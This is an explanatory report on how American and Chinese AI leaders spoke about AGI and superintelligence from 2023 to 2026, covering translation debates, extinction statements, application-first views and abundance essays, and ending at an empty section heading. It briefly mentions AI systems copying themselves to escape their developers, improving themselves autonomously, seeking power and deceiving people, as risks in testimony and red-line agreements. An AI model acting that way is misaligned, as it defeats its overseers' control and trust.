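# How Chinese and American AI leaders have talked about AGI, 2023 to 2026

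## What AGI talk is, who speaks, and how to compare it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Both terms were once used mainly by researchers and novelists. Since 2023, the heads of the largest AI companies in the United States and China have used them in front of legislators and shareholders to explain what they are building, to justify the large sums invested in it, and occasionally to warn that it could kill everyone.

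These leaders have changed their message more than once. In 2023, several of the best-known Americans signed warnings that AI could cause human extinction. By 2025, most of them were promising abundance, meaning great gains in wealth, health and science, and urging their government to stay ahead of China. In 2026, many returned to warnings, this time with proposals to slow down. Most of the Chinese leaders started from an application-first position, which holds that a company should put AI to use in products and industry instead of pursuing AGI for its own sake. After the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, more of them named AGI as their goal, and some named superintelligence.

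### The companies and their speakers

Eleven companies supply most of the statements.

| Company | What it is | Main speakers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Maker of ChatGPT | Sam Altman, chief executive; Greg Brockman, president |
| Anthropic | Maker of the Claude models | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | Google's AI laboratory, maker of Gemini | Demis Hassabis, chief executive |
| Meta | Owner of Facebook and Instagram | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive |
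| DeepSeek | Hangzhou laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer | Liang Wenfeng, founder |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud group, maker of the Qwen models | Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), chief executive |
| Baidu | China's main search company | Robin Li, co-founder |
| Tencent | Owner of WeChat | Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist, formerly at OpenAI |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai abroad | Beijing model developer, listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Tang Jie, founder; Zhang Peng, chief executive |
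| Moonshot AI | Start-up behind the Kimi models | Yang Zhilin, founder |
| MiniMax | Shanghai developer of video, speech and chat models, also listed since January 2026 | Yan Junjie, founder |

### What the speakers mean by the words

The definitions above are loose because the speakers disagree about the details. In a 2025 talk quoted at length in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), Eddie Wu described AGI as a system "with human-level general cognitive abilities". For Wu, ASI comes after AGI, surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself. Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an August 2026 opinion piece by Yang Yanqing and An Xu, sets a far higher bar for ASI. Their ASI would have to outperform whole organisations of tens of thousands of top experts, consistently and in almost every field, so a system could easily meet Wu's definition without meeting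 theirs.

OpenAI now uses the term AGI loosely. In September 2026, at a press briefing before the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term, which seems right, at least for that briefing.

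Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and prefers to describe what it refers to. Chinese scholars have also complained about the term. Liu, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* (roughly, "The Complex Faces of AGI"), finds no consistent definition or yardstick in the technical literature and a good deal of overstatement in promotional literature. The Trump administration has officially called all AI "Super Intelligence", capitalised, since September 2026, which adds to the confusion.

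### 通用人工智能

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous. It combines 通用, which means "general" or "general-purpose", with 人工智能, the ordinary word for AI. Writers can use it for human-level AI or for any system that handles many kinds of task, where older systems handled one.

How an official Chinese statement on AI reads in English can depend heavily on how 通用人工智能 is translated. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the 24-member body near the top of the Chinese Communist Party, met under Xi Jinping to discuss the economy. The readout, the official published account of the meeting, included this sentence: 要重视通用人工智能发展,营造创新生态,重视防范风险. Heide's translation in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* is close to word for word: the country should attach importance to developing general AI, build an innovation ecosystem for it, and attach importance to preventing risks.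 Heide adds that translators can render the term as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

China's own state media did not settle on one English wording. Xinhua, the state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), while CGTN, the state broadcaster, used "general artificial intelligence" in *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023). Irene and Westgarth used the American acronym in the headline of *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* and treated the sentence as Xi's own, although the readout attributes it to "the meeting". In Hong Kong, Jiang and Feng reported in *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* that China's leaders had gone public with concerns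 about the potential risks from AGI. Someone who read only that report might think the Politburo was worried about machines escaping control, but the Chinese clause about risk is three words long and names no specific risk.

Party newspapers then explained the term but left its meaning unclear. The *People's Daily* contrasted general AI with specialised AI that can only do one job, and Chan takes this as a sign that Beijing meant general-purpose AI, not AGI in the American sense. But the same passage also calls general AI "strong AI" and credits it with human-like inference and creative problem-solving. Heide reports that the *Economic Daily* listed its traits as "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". These descriptions go well beyond a versatile chatbot of 2023 but stop short of a machine that matches people at most work.

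The argument started again in March 2026, when the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets Chinese policy up to 2030, called for exploring paths to develop 通用人工智能. Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), reads the term as "general-purpose" AI. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the same passage of the Plan deals with general-purpose large models separately, under a different name, so the term must mean something more. Qian has the better case on the wording, because general-purpose models already exist and there would be little reason to explore a path to them. But the wording doesn't settle what Beijing wants from the technology. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, cautions that the Chinese term need not carry the connotations of the English one, while the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI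 Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the opposite view. Ordinary readers have the same trouble. In the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the person who posted the news took the phrase to mean AGI, then wavered when another user brought up the translation.

Company leaders are usually clearer than officials about whether they mean AGI. Liang Wenfeng told an interviewer in 2024, "我们目的地是AGI" ("Our destination is AGI"), using the English letters. Wu explained what he meant. We can safely count a Chinese statement as talk of AGI if it uses those letters or describes human-level ability, even if researchers dispute whether the two countries picture the same machine. The term 通用人工智能 in a policy document is not enough on its own.

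### Five questions to put to a text

Checking whether a speaker made a given claim is easier than comparing tone across two languages and four years. Five yes-or-no questions about such claims cover most of what has changed.

1. Does the speaker name AGI or superintelligence as the company's goal? OpenAI (2026) does so in the first line of its public policy agenda, where its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". So does Zhang Peng, who has said that Zhipu's original aim was to find out what AGI is. A forecast that somebody will build AGI does not count. An executive who avoids the acronym but describes the same thing does.

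2. Does the speaker predict recursive self-improvement, that is, AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors? Amodei did in January 2026, when, by Qian's account, he described models good enough at coding and research to help make the next generation, which would speed up the one after. A boast that programmers now use AI tools is a no.

3. Does the speaker name loss of control or extinction as a risk? Deepfakes, data leaks and lost jobs are real worries, but they belong elsewhere. Altman and Brockman meet the test in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, where they give human control as a reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

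4. Does the speaker promise abundance? The promise has to be a large one, such as cures for major diseases or an end to scarcity. Cheaper customer service is a sales pitch.

5. Does the speaker invoke national competition, in the sense that their own country must stay ahead of the other or catch up with it? Yao Shunyu of Tencent is a borderline case. He argued in January 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical path once others have validated it. That compares the two countries without telling anyone to win, so it is closer to a no.

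The method is crude because it scores half a sentence on extinction the same as a forty-page essay. A long essay is also more likely to get a yes than a two-minute answer at a conference, so the fairest comparisons are between texts of the same kind. A no means only that the speaker did not raise the matter in that text, not that they reject it. A yes to one question doesn't rule out a yes to another. For example, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the same document in which they ask for limits on it.

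### What a public statement can show

A public statement is good evidence of what a speaker wants an audience to hear, weaker evidence of what the speaker believes, and sometimes poor evidence of what the company is doing.

The audience matters when comparing these statements. Zhang Peng gave one of the fullest Chinese accounts of the road to AGI in an interview just before Zhipu went public. Brockman announced the AGI era to reporters who had come to hear about a product. Qian grants that Chinese speakers have mixed motives (commercial positioning, agreement with state slogans, a wish to stand out intellectually) and says the same of Americans. Qian still sees more than coordinated messaging in what the Chinese speakers say, because company founders, academics and scientists close to the state describe a similar route to AGI. That is a fair point, but people who read each other's speeches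 can also converge without much private conviction.

According to Costigan in DigiChina's forum, American debate about AGI is largely a reaction to laboratories' announcements, which also move markets. In China, companies take their cues from official slogans such as "AI+", the campaign to spread AI through the economy, and they know how far they can go. American executives therefore have some reason to make AGI sound close, while Chinese executives have some reason to make AI sound useful. Statements that go against these incentives deserve more weight, so a Chinese founder's admission of being behind is more informative than a promise to help manufacturers. American warnings are harder to judge, because executives who warn that their product may become dangerously powerful are also promoting it as powerful.

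What companies and governments say about AI can overstate or understate what they are doing. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was already generating 80% of its newly committed code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, had reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed records of its own work back into training. Qian argues that, by most technical readings, both were attempting recursive self-improvement, but neither used the phrase, so both would score a no on the second of the five questions. Official silence is also hard to interpret. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on an April 2025 Politburo session that the readout did not mention AGI, superintelligence, or even large language models, which Chinese officials had certainly heard of. Chan prefers to judge the government's intentions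 by its conduct: whether Beijing rushes to import the best American chips, takes over private data centres, or stops companies from giving their models away. In early 2026 he found it doing none of these.

Sources also differ in how the words reached the page. An official text, such as a company's essay or a government readout, is reliable for its wording, but lawyers and press officers have usually reviewed it. In a magazine feature such as *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), which draws on long interviews with OpenAI's leaders, the journalist picks the quotations. Leaked remarks can be franker, because the speaker had a smaller audience in mind, but somebody chose what to leak and the speaker may never confirm it. Much of the Chinese record falls somewhere in between. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, where Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin,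 Yao Shunyu and Alibaba's Lin Junyang all spoke. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is a valuable record of it, but it is an English translation of an unofficial transcript from Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese influencer account. The translation is weak support for an argument that depends on a single word, so in those cases it makes sense to check the Chinese.

The last problem is who gets heard, because attention follows products. Combs (2026), in *Who is Zhilin Yang?*, introduced Moonshot's founder to readers in July 2026 because the company's new model had just shaken American stocks, though Yang had named the company for its mission to reach AGI years before. For a long time Western observers treated DeepSeek as the only Chinese laboratory that cared about AGI, which Qian considers a mistake. The opposite mistake is to quote the few founders who love the subject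 as if they spoke for the whole industry. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the telecoms company Huawei, says that China's concern is to use AI on practical problems of development, and leaves AGI to the Americans. A 2026 article in a Chinese computing journal, *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*, argues that it is not and calls for "trustworthy and usable AI" instead. The field is also growing faster than observers' lists of familiar names. Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, describes three large Chinese companies from other parts of the tech industry, the local counterparts of Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, that are now developing their own language models.

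## 2023 to mid-2024: American extinction warnings and Chinese talk of applications

Between 16 and 30 May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license companies like OpenAI, published a plan for governing superintelligence, and signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. During the same two weeks, Robin Li told a conference in Tianjin that the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation, not the uncertainty of innovation, according to China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023). The contrast is real, but it is weaker when we consider who signed what and which Chinese founders were already talking about AGI.

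### What the Americans asked for

Altman testified on 16 May before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to a Quartz summary a week later, he wanted a new agency to license the development of large-scale models, along with safety standards and audits. In the rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), Altman also said that the agency should be able to revoke licences and that testers should check whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer.

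Altman was less direct about extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted an old line of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have meant its effect on jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. He said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that he had still not named it.

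Six days later, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. They wrote of "existential risk" and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outdo experts in most domains and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations. They wanted an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment. Tracking computing power and electricity use would make the scheme easier to enforce. Companies could start following parts of it voluntarily, and individual countries could then write it into their own rules.

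They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project for the developers to join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. The yearly limit is an early version of pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without halting it. They admitted that making a superintelligence safe was still an open research question.

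The three founders' proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023. It exempted models below the threshold from licences and audits, and the founders judged the risks of existing systems to be about as large as those of other internet technologies, so the products OpenAI was then selling fell outside the scheme. The founders were asking for rules on products that nobody yet had. That doesn't make their warning insincere, because they said plainly that they were worried about later systems with "power beyond any technology yet created".

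The three founders also explained why they were building something they considered so dangerous. They expected astonishing economic growth and improvements in the quality of life, and they thought that stopping would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. The theme of abundance was therefore already present in 2023, alongside the existential warning. The theme of competition was still missing, since the founders named no rival country and the international authority they had in mind would have had to cover China too. When Altman next testified in Congress, in May 2025, the subject was how to beat China, and according to Fortune (2025) he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down.

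On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the best-known text of the period, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not ask for a law, an agency or a pause, whereas an open letter from Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had called two months earlier for a six-month moratorium on next-generation systems. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) compared the two the day the statement came out. Chief executives could sign the statement without promising to do anything differently, which probably helped to attract so many of them.

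Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, and the chief executives of two smaller developers, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Most of the leading American laboratories were therefore represented. Meta was the large exception, and the release notes that none of its leaders had joined.

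### The Chinese names

The press release mentioned "AI professors from Chinese universities" without naming them. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) identified them as Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center's list of leading signatories also includes Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, and Alvin Wang Graylin, who signed as China president of HTC, a Taiwanese maker of phones and virtual-reality headsets.

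None of the five led a company that was developing large AI models. Ya-Qin Zhang came closest. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, identifies him as a former president of Baidu. By 2023 he was running an institute at Tsinghua. Tsinghua AIR's *2023夏季达沃斯|张亚勤:AI时代要给创业者、科研人员、企业更多信心* (2023) records his remarks at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin, a month after he signed. Zhang called generative AI a path towards AGI, though not yet AGI, and welcomed the nearly one hundred Chinese generative AI companies that had appeared in about six months. Like the American executives, he thought AI might be an extinction risk but wanted people to keep building it.

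The absence of Chinese company heads from the extinction statement is weak evidence of what they believed. An American non-profit collected the signatures and confirmed them by email or personal contact, and it may never have approached Baidu or Alibaba. What Chinese executives said at home is better evidence. Robin Li spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 26 May, eight days after his remark about stagnation and four days before the extinction statement. Most of his speech was about the benefits of large models, but he also called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. To Concordia AI's knowledge, this was the first public reference to the subject by the chief executive of a major Chinese tech company (*AI Safety in China #1*).

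Li wanted the countries with advanced AI to cooperate on rules, and he described that cooperation using one of Xi Jinping's foreign-policy slogans. He also made a commercial argument that a country has to enter the field first if it wants to help set the rules and compete globally. On the third of the five questions, about loss of control, the answer for Li is yes, but the only evidence is a short passage in a speech about something else.

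Chinese officials and scientists were more outspoken about AI's risks than Chinese executives. At the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023, Zeng Yi warned of "a risk of causing human extinction", though he doubted that current models were really intelligent. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked for assurance that humanity "has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Altman had voiced similar concerns a month earlier at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference. He called for global cooperation with China on reducing AI risks and invited Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

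Chinese laboratories did much less. In October 2023, Concordia issued a 160-page study, whose summary appears in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. Concordia found that frontier risks had become a common topic among Chinese experts, but that laboratories had taken a "passive approach" to governing themselves. They published general ethics principles and tested their models more for truthfulness and toxic content than for dangerous capabilities.

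Company names did appear on a joint warning ten months after the extinction statement. In March 2024 the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, came to Beijing. Among the 24 people who signed the resulting document were Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, and Li Hang of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They agreed on red lines that AI systems should never cross, including replicating or improving themselves autonomously, seeking power and deceiving people. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* found the two signatures notable because neither man had previously expressed major concerns about frontier risks, and cautioned that the document bound their companies to nothing. (Zhipu went a step further in May, when it joined the voluntary safety commitments that governments and companies announced in Seoul.)

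Still, the academics' signatures on the extinction statement in May 2023 seem to have mattered in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits senior Chinese figures with making AI safety a legitimate policy topic there by signing the statement and attending Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, though it ranked below economic growth.

### Robin Li's case against more models

Li mentioned loss of control only in passing. For more than a year, he kept saying that Chinese companies were building too many models and too few applications.

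On 4 May 2023, Robin Li was still talking to Baidu staff about the race to catch OpenAI. Tencent's transcript, *李彦宏内部讲话:也许很快赶上ChatGPT 也许永远赶不上* (2023), takes its title from his admission that Baidu might catch up with ChatGPT soon, or never. He said computing power alone would not put Baidu ahead in 通用人工智能, because a company can buy computing power but has to develop its own ability to innovate. The term is ambiguous, so this doesn't establish that Baidu was aiming for human-level AI. By late June, according to China Daily (2023), he was praising China's strengths in finding uses for AI and recommending specialised models.

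Li made the full argument at the X-Lake Forum in Shenzhen on 15 November 2023. *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models* (Deng, 2023) reports him as saying that China had 238 large language models in October, up from 79 in June, but hardly any successful AI applications that the public could name. "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models," Li said. By AI-native he meant products that could not exist without the new models, much as WeChat could not exist without the smartphone. He wanted the government to encourage such products through policy.

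ThePrint also quotes Li as saying that industries, companies "and even cities" were stocking up on chips and building computing centres to train their own models from scratch. He compared this to every firm writing its own operating system. He thought a few large models would be enough, and that everybody else should build on top of them.

Li was blunter in July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said 没有应用的基础模型一文不值, or "a foundation model without applications is worth nothing" (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2024, in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily). He conceded that the "war of a hundred models" had improved China's ability to catch up with the best foreign systems, but said it had used a huge amount of computing power. Chen (2024), in *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting*, quotes him mocking the industry's news cycle of "shocking announcements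 today, epic updates tomorrow".

Li's examples of good applications were modest and did not resemble the American theme of abundance. A courier company's customers could send a parcel with one picture or one sentence, which cut the time per order from more than three minutes to 19 seconds. About 30% of Baidu's new code came from AI. He warned developers against what he called the super-app trap, the belief that only a product with a billion daily users counts as a success. Liu (2024), in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*, adds that Li was most hopeful about agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, in fields such as healthcare, finance and farming.

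Li had a commercial interest in these arguments, though he could still be right about the waste. Baidu had released its model, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, and wanted to be one of the few suppliers whose models everyone else would build on. In the same Shanghai speech, he argued that commercial closed models beat open ones of similar size on cost and speed, which was also an argument for buying from a company like Baidu.

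### Why applications looked like the better bet

Chips were scarce in China because Washington had restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips since October 2022, and companies hoarded what they could get. Nunwick (2023) notes in *Baidu CEO warns businesses could be wasting resources racing to GenAI* that the Chinese start-up 01.AI had stockpiled more than a year's supply from Nvidia because it expected further restrictions. When a country can import only a limited number of chips, every duplicate model uses some that a better project could have had. American laboratories could keep buying enough chips for duplicate projects for much longer.

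Money was also short. VOI's *Baidu CEO Warns Potential Resources Concession In China's Big Language Model Development* placed the Shenzhen speech in the context of market worries about a shake-out, because model developers had not found a profitable business. Venture capitalists were openly wary of research without a product. Liang Wenfeng sought outside backers for DeepSeek in the spring of 2023. He said that many of them needed a way to cash out and wanted something to sell quickly, so a company that put research first would struggle to raise money from them. He could go ahead because he had a hedge fund, High-Flyer, to finance the work, which most founders did not.

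Li had been calling for applications since 2023, before a price war made the revenue problem worse. DeepSeek started the price war in May 2024 with a model that was very cheap to run, and the big platforms cut their own prices in response. Selling plain access to a model now brought in very little, which made it a weaker alternative to building applications.

The role of regulation is harder to judge. China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones on 13 July. Concordia AI interprets the final text as having dropped some of the harshest demands, such as the requirement that everything a model generates be true and accurate. The final rules also seem to exempt research that is not open to the public, and possibly tools that businesses use internally. If so, a company selling AI to factories or banks faced fewer rules than one offering a public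 chatbot, which would favour industrial applications. Li didn't make this argument, and in June 2023 he was asking for comprehensive legal frameworks.

### The founders who named AGI

Liang, unlike Li, was talking about AGI in this period. When High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023, it said it wanted to "explore the essence of AGI", as translated by Fortune (2025). A month later Liang gave his first public interview in more than a decade of business, available in English as 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). Asked why a fund that traded shares by algorithm would build a language model, he answered that the project was not directly related to finance. He said AGI was perhaps one of the hardest things left to do, so his team was asking how to do it, not why. He thought language models were probably a necessary step towards it. DeepSeek would do research rather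 than build applications or industry-specific products.

That was in May 2023, the same month as the American warnings. Hardly anyone outside China paid attention at the time, more than a year and a half before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

Liang spoke to the same publication again in July 2024, about two weeks after Li's speech in Shanghai. The interviewer was the journalist Lily Yu, and the English version is ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. This is the interview in which he called AGI DeepSeek's destination. He said it could be two, five or ten years away, and would in any case come within our lifetimes. Chan observes that Chinese tech leaders don't offer the very short timelines common in America. Liang's range is wide enough to fit that observation, though two years would not have been an unusual forecast in San Francisco. He also contradicted most of his peers on resources, saying that the embargo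 on advanced chips was a problem for DeepSeek and that money never had been.

Liang also had a complaint about Chinese industry, almost the reverse of Li's. He thought Chinese companies had grown used to making money from applications of other people's inventions. They could now afford to do original research, in his view, but lacked the confidence and the habit. He did not mention extinction or loss of control in either interview, so on the five questions he is a clear yes on the goal and a no on the risk.

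The early record is thinner for the other two founders. Yang Zhilin explained the name of Moonshot AI only later, but the name dates from the company's start in 2023. Zhang Peng was also looking back several years when he described Zhipu's original aim, and founders tend to remember their beginnings as grander than they were. *Super intelligence*, a Tsinghua University slide deck by his colleague Tang Jie, may be closer to the time. It is undated, but it cites a paper from August 2023 and reuses slides marked 2019 about a coming generation of AI with human-like cognition. This supports an early interest in the subject but doesn't establish when Tang first used the word "superintelligence".

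### How much of China was application-first?

Li's own figures are evidence against calling the whole country application-first. China had 238 language models, many of them built by city governments and firms from other industries, so Li was arguing against what the industry was already doing. But training a model is not the same as pursuing AGI, and many of the 238 were probably built to look modern or to get chips while they were still available.

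Liang saw too little original research, while Li saw too many models. Both can be true if most of the models were made with copied methods, which seems the most likely explanation. In that case, a large part of the Chinese industry was reproducing ChatGPT in 2023 rather than pursuing AGI or making useful applications.

The label fits Baidu well from mid-2023 on. It probably also fits most of the other large Chinese companies, which faced the same pressures. But none of their chief executives made the case as often or as plainly as Li, so his speeches can't be assumed to reflect the views of Alibaba or Tencent. The label does not fit DeepSeek at all. Moonshot and Zhipu fall in between, because they named AGI as their aim but, unlike DeepSeek, had outside investors to satisfy.

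Many people in China saw no need to choose between building applications and pursuing AGI. As the Shanghai conference closed in July 2024, China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024) reported the view of experts there that practical uses of models that handle text, images and sound were themselves leading towards AGI, with industry-specific models and agents appearing along the way. Chinese legal scholars had taken a similar view in a draft AI law that March. They defined 通用人工智能 (AGI) as a system with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in many domains, without comparing it to human intelligence. Under that definition, a company could pursue AGI while working on practical applications such as handling parcels.

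## Mid-2024 to 2025: American leaders turn to abundance and competition with China

In July 2024, while Robin Li and Liang Wenfeng were giving Chinese AI companies opposite advice, Sam Altman argued in the Washington Post (25 July) that Americans had to stay ahead of China. A little over a year earlier, he had called for an international authority to inspect the most powerful AI projects. By the end of 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published accounts of how good life with advanced AI could be, and OpenAI was asking the US government to help it build faster than China.

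### Altman on who will control AI

Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*, quotes Altman as asking whether the United States and its allies would "advance a global AI that spreads the technology's benefits", or whether authoritarian governments would use AI to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote. He thought America's lead was "far from guaranteed" and cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that an authoritarian government that got ahead could force companies to share user data and could develop new cyberweapons.

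He proposed a coalition led by the United States. It would need security measures to protect its lead, far more data centres and power plants, and a "commercial diplomacy policy" of export controls and foreign investment rules. It would also need new ways of setting world norms for AI, for which he pointed to bodies such as ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses.

In 2023 Altman had used the International Atomic Energy Agency as his model, which, unlike ICANN, sends inspectors. The bigger change was that the new coalition was supposed to keep China behind, whereas the 2023 authority could only have worked with China as a member. Altman's main worry had also moved from what a superintelligence might do to which governments would have the best AI.

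GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noticed an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group for AI safety laws, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called these measures insufficient. The criticism seems fair, since nothing on the list as Ma reports it would have limited what OpenAI could build.

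### Two essays on a good future

Two months later, on 23 September 2024, Altman published a short essay about abundance, "The Intelligence Age", on his personal website. He thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*, points out that this could mean anything from about five to fourteen years. Altman promised "massive prosperity" and expected that fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. He admitted that some jobs would disappear, but said that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.

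Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) observed that Altman didn't try to answer the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators. He had signed a statement about that fear sixteen months earlier. He warned instead about a shortage of computers. Without enough infrastructure, he wrote, AI would be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. His remedy was more chips and more energy, which he had also called for in July as a way to beat China.

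Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October and was about ten times as long. In it, he imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running as millions of copies, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then tried to work out how much such an AI would help.

Amodei asked about intelligence what economists ask about labour or land, which is how much difference a little more of it makes. He thought it would make a large difference in biology. He estimated that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive more than half of the field's progress, though only about one is made each year. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have been made years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise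 that it could edit genes. Amodei inferred that biology is short of talent, and that AI systems working as researchers could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. Experiments would still take time and data would still be scarce, so he expected 50 to 100 years of biological progress to take five to ten years rather than happen all at once.

He was less sure about the economy, because people and institutions are harder to speed up. His "dream scenario" was 20% annual growth in the developing world, enough to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within a decade.

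He saw no strong reason to believe that AI would favour democracy or peace, since it would help with propaganda and surveillance. Democracies would therefore have to make sure they came out ahead. He described an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. If this worked, the result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

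This strategy is Altman's coalition with the military part made explicit. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote that it was gaining ground among American and allied national security, technology and AI safety people. He also wrote that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, used the same name for it.

### Why the two essays resemble each other

Altman and Amodei are rivals with different reputations, but their essays resemble each other. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a paper from Columbia University, compares the two essays as examples of a "sociotechnical imaginary". In the study of science and society, this term means a vision of a desirable future, reachable through technology, that institutions keep presenting in public until it becomes widely shared. Scholars first applied it to governments, for example in work on how states promoted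 nuclear power.

Barkett read each essay closely for what it includes, what it leaves out and how its wording serves its writer's position, then looked for what the two had in common. Both were by chief executives, addressed a general audience and appeared within weeks of each other. Competitors have good reason to sound different, so if they build their essays in the same way, Barkett reasons, the position of their companies is probably part of the reason.

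Barkett found four shared moves:

- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei says that AI leaders who talk like prophets put him off, and goes on to predict the end of most diseases.
- AGI appears as the next step in history and not as the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences, and sums up decades of disputed research as "deep learning worked".
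- The writer admits a risk and immediately absorbs it into the optimistic story, as Altman does with the lamplighter.
- The company becomes indispensable without ever appearing as a business. Both writers say "we" in a way that slides between humanity and the firm, and neither mentions revenue or investors.

Barkett concludes that the shared structure reflects the two firms' position as well as their leaders' personalities or publicity strategies. Barkett acknowledges that the paper covers only two documents and cannot show whether they persuaded readers, and that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the similarity.

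Barkett's reading of Altman is convincing, but the reading of Amodei is less so, because it counts Amodei's doubts as part of the technique. Barkett's test for real doubts is whether they narrow the claims that follow, and Amodei's remarks on democracy come close to passing it. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and offers the entente as a plan for that reason. The companies' position as leading developers may explain why the 2024 essays look alike, but it can't by itself explain why the leaders' message changed, because OpenAI and Anthropic already held that position in May 2023, when both their chief executives signed the extinction statement.

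### DeepSeek, chips and the White House

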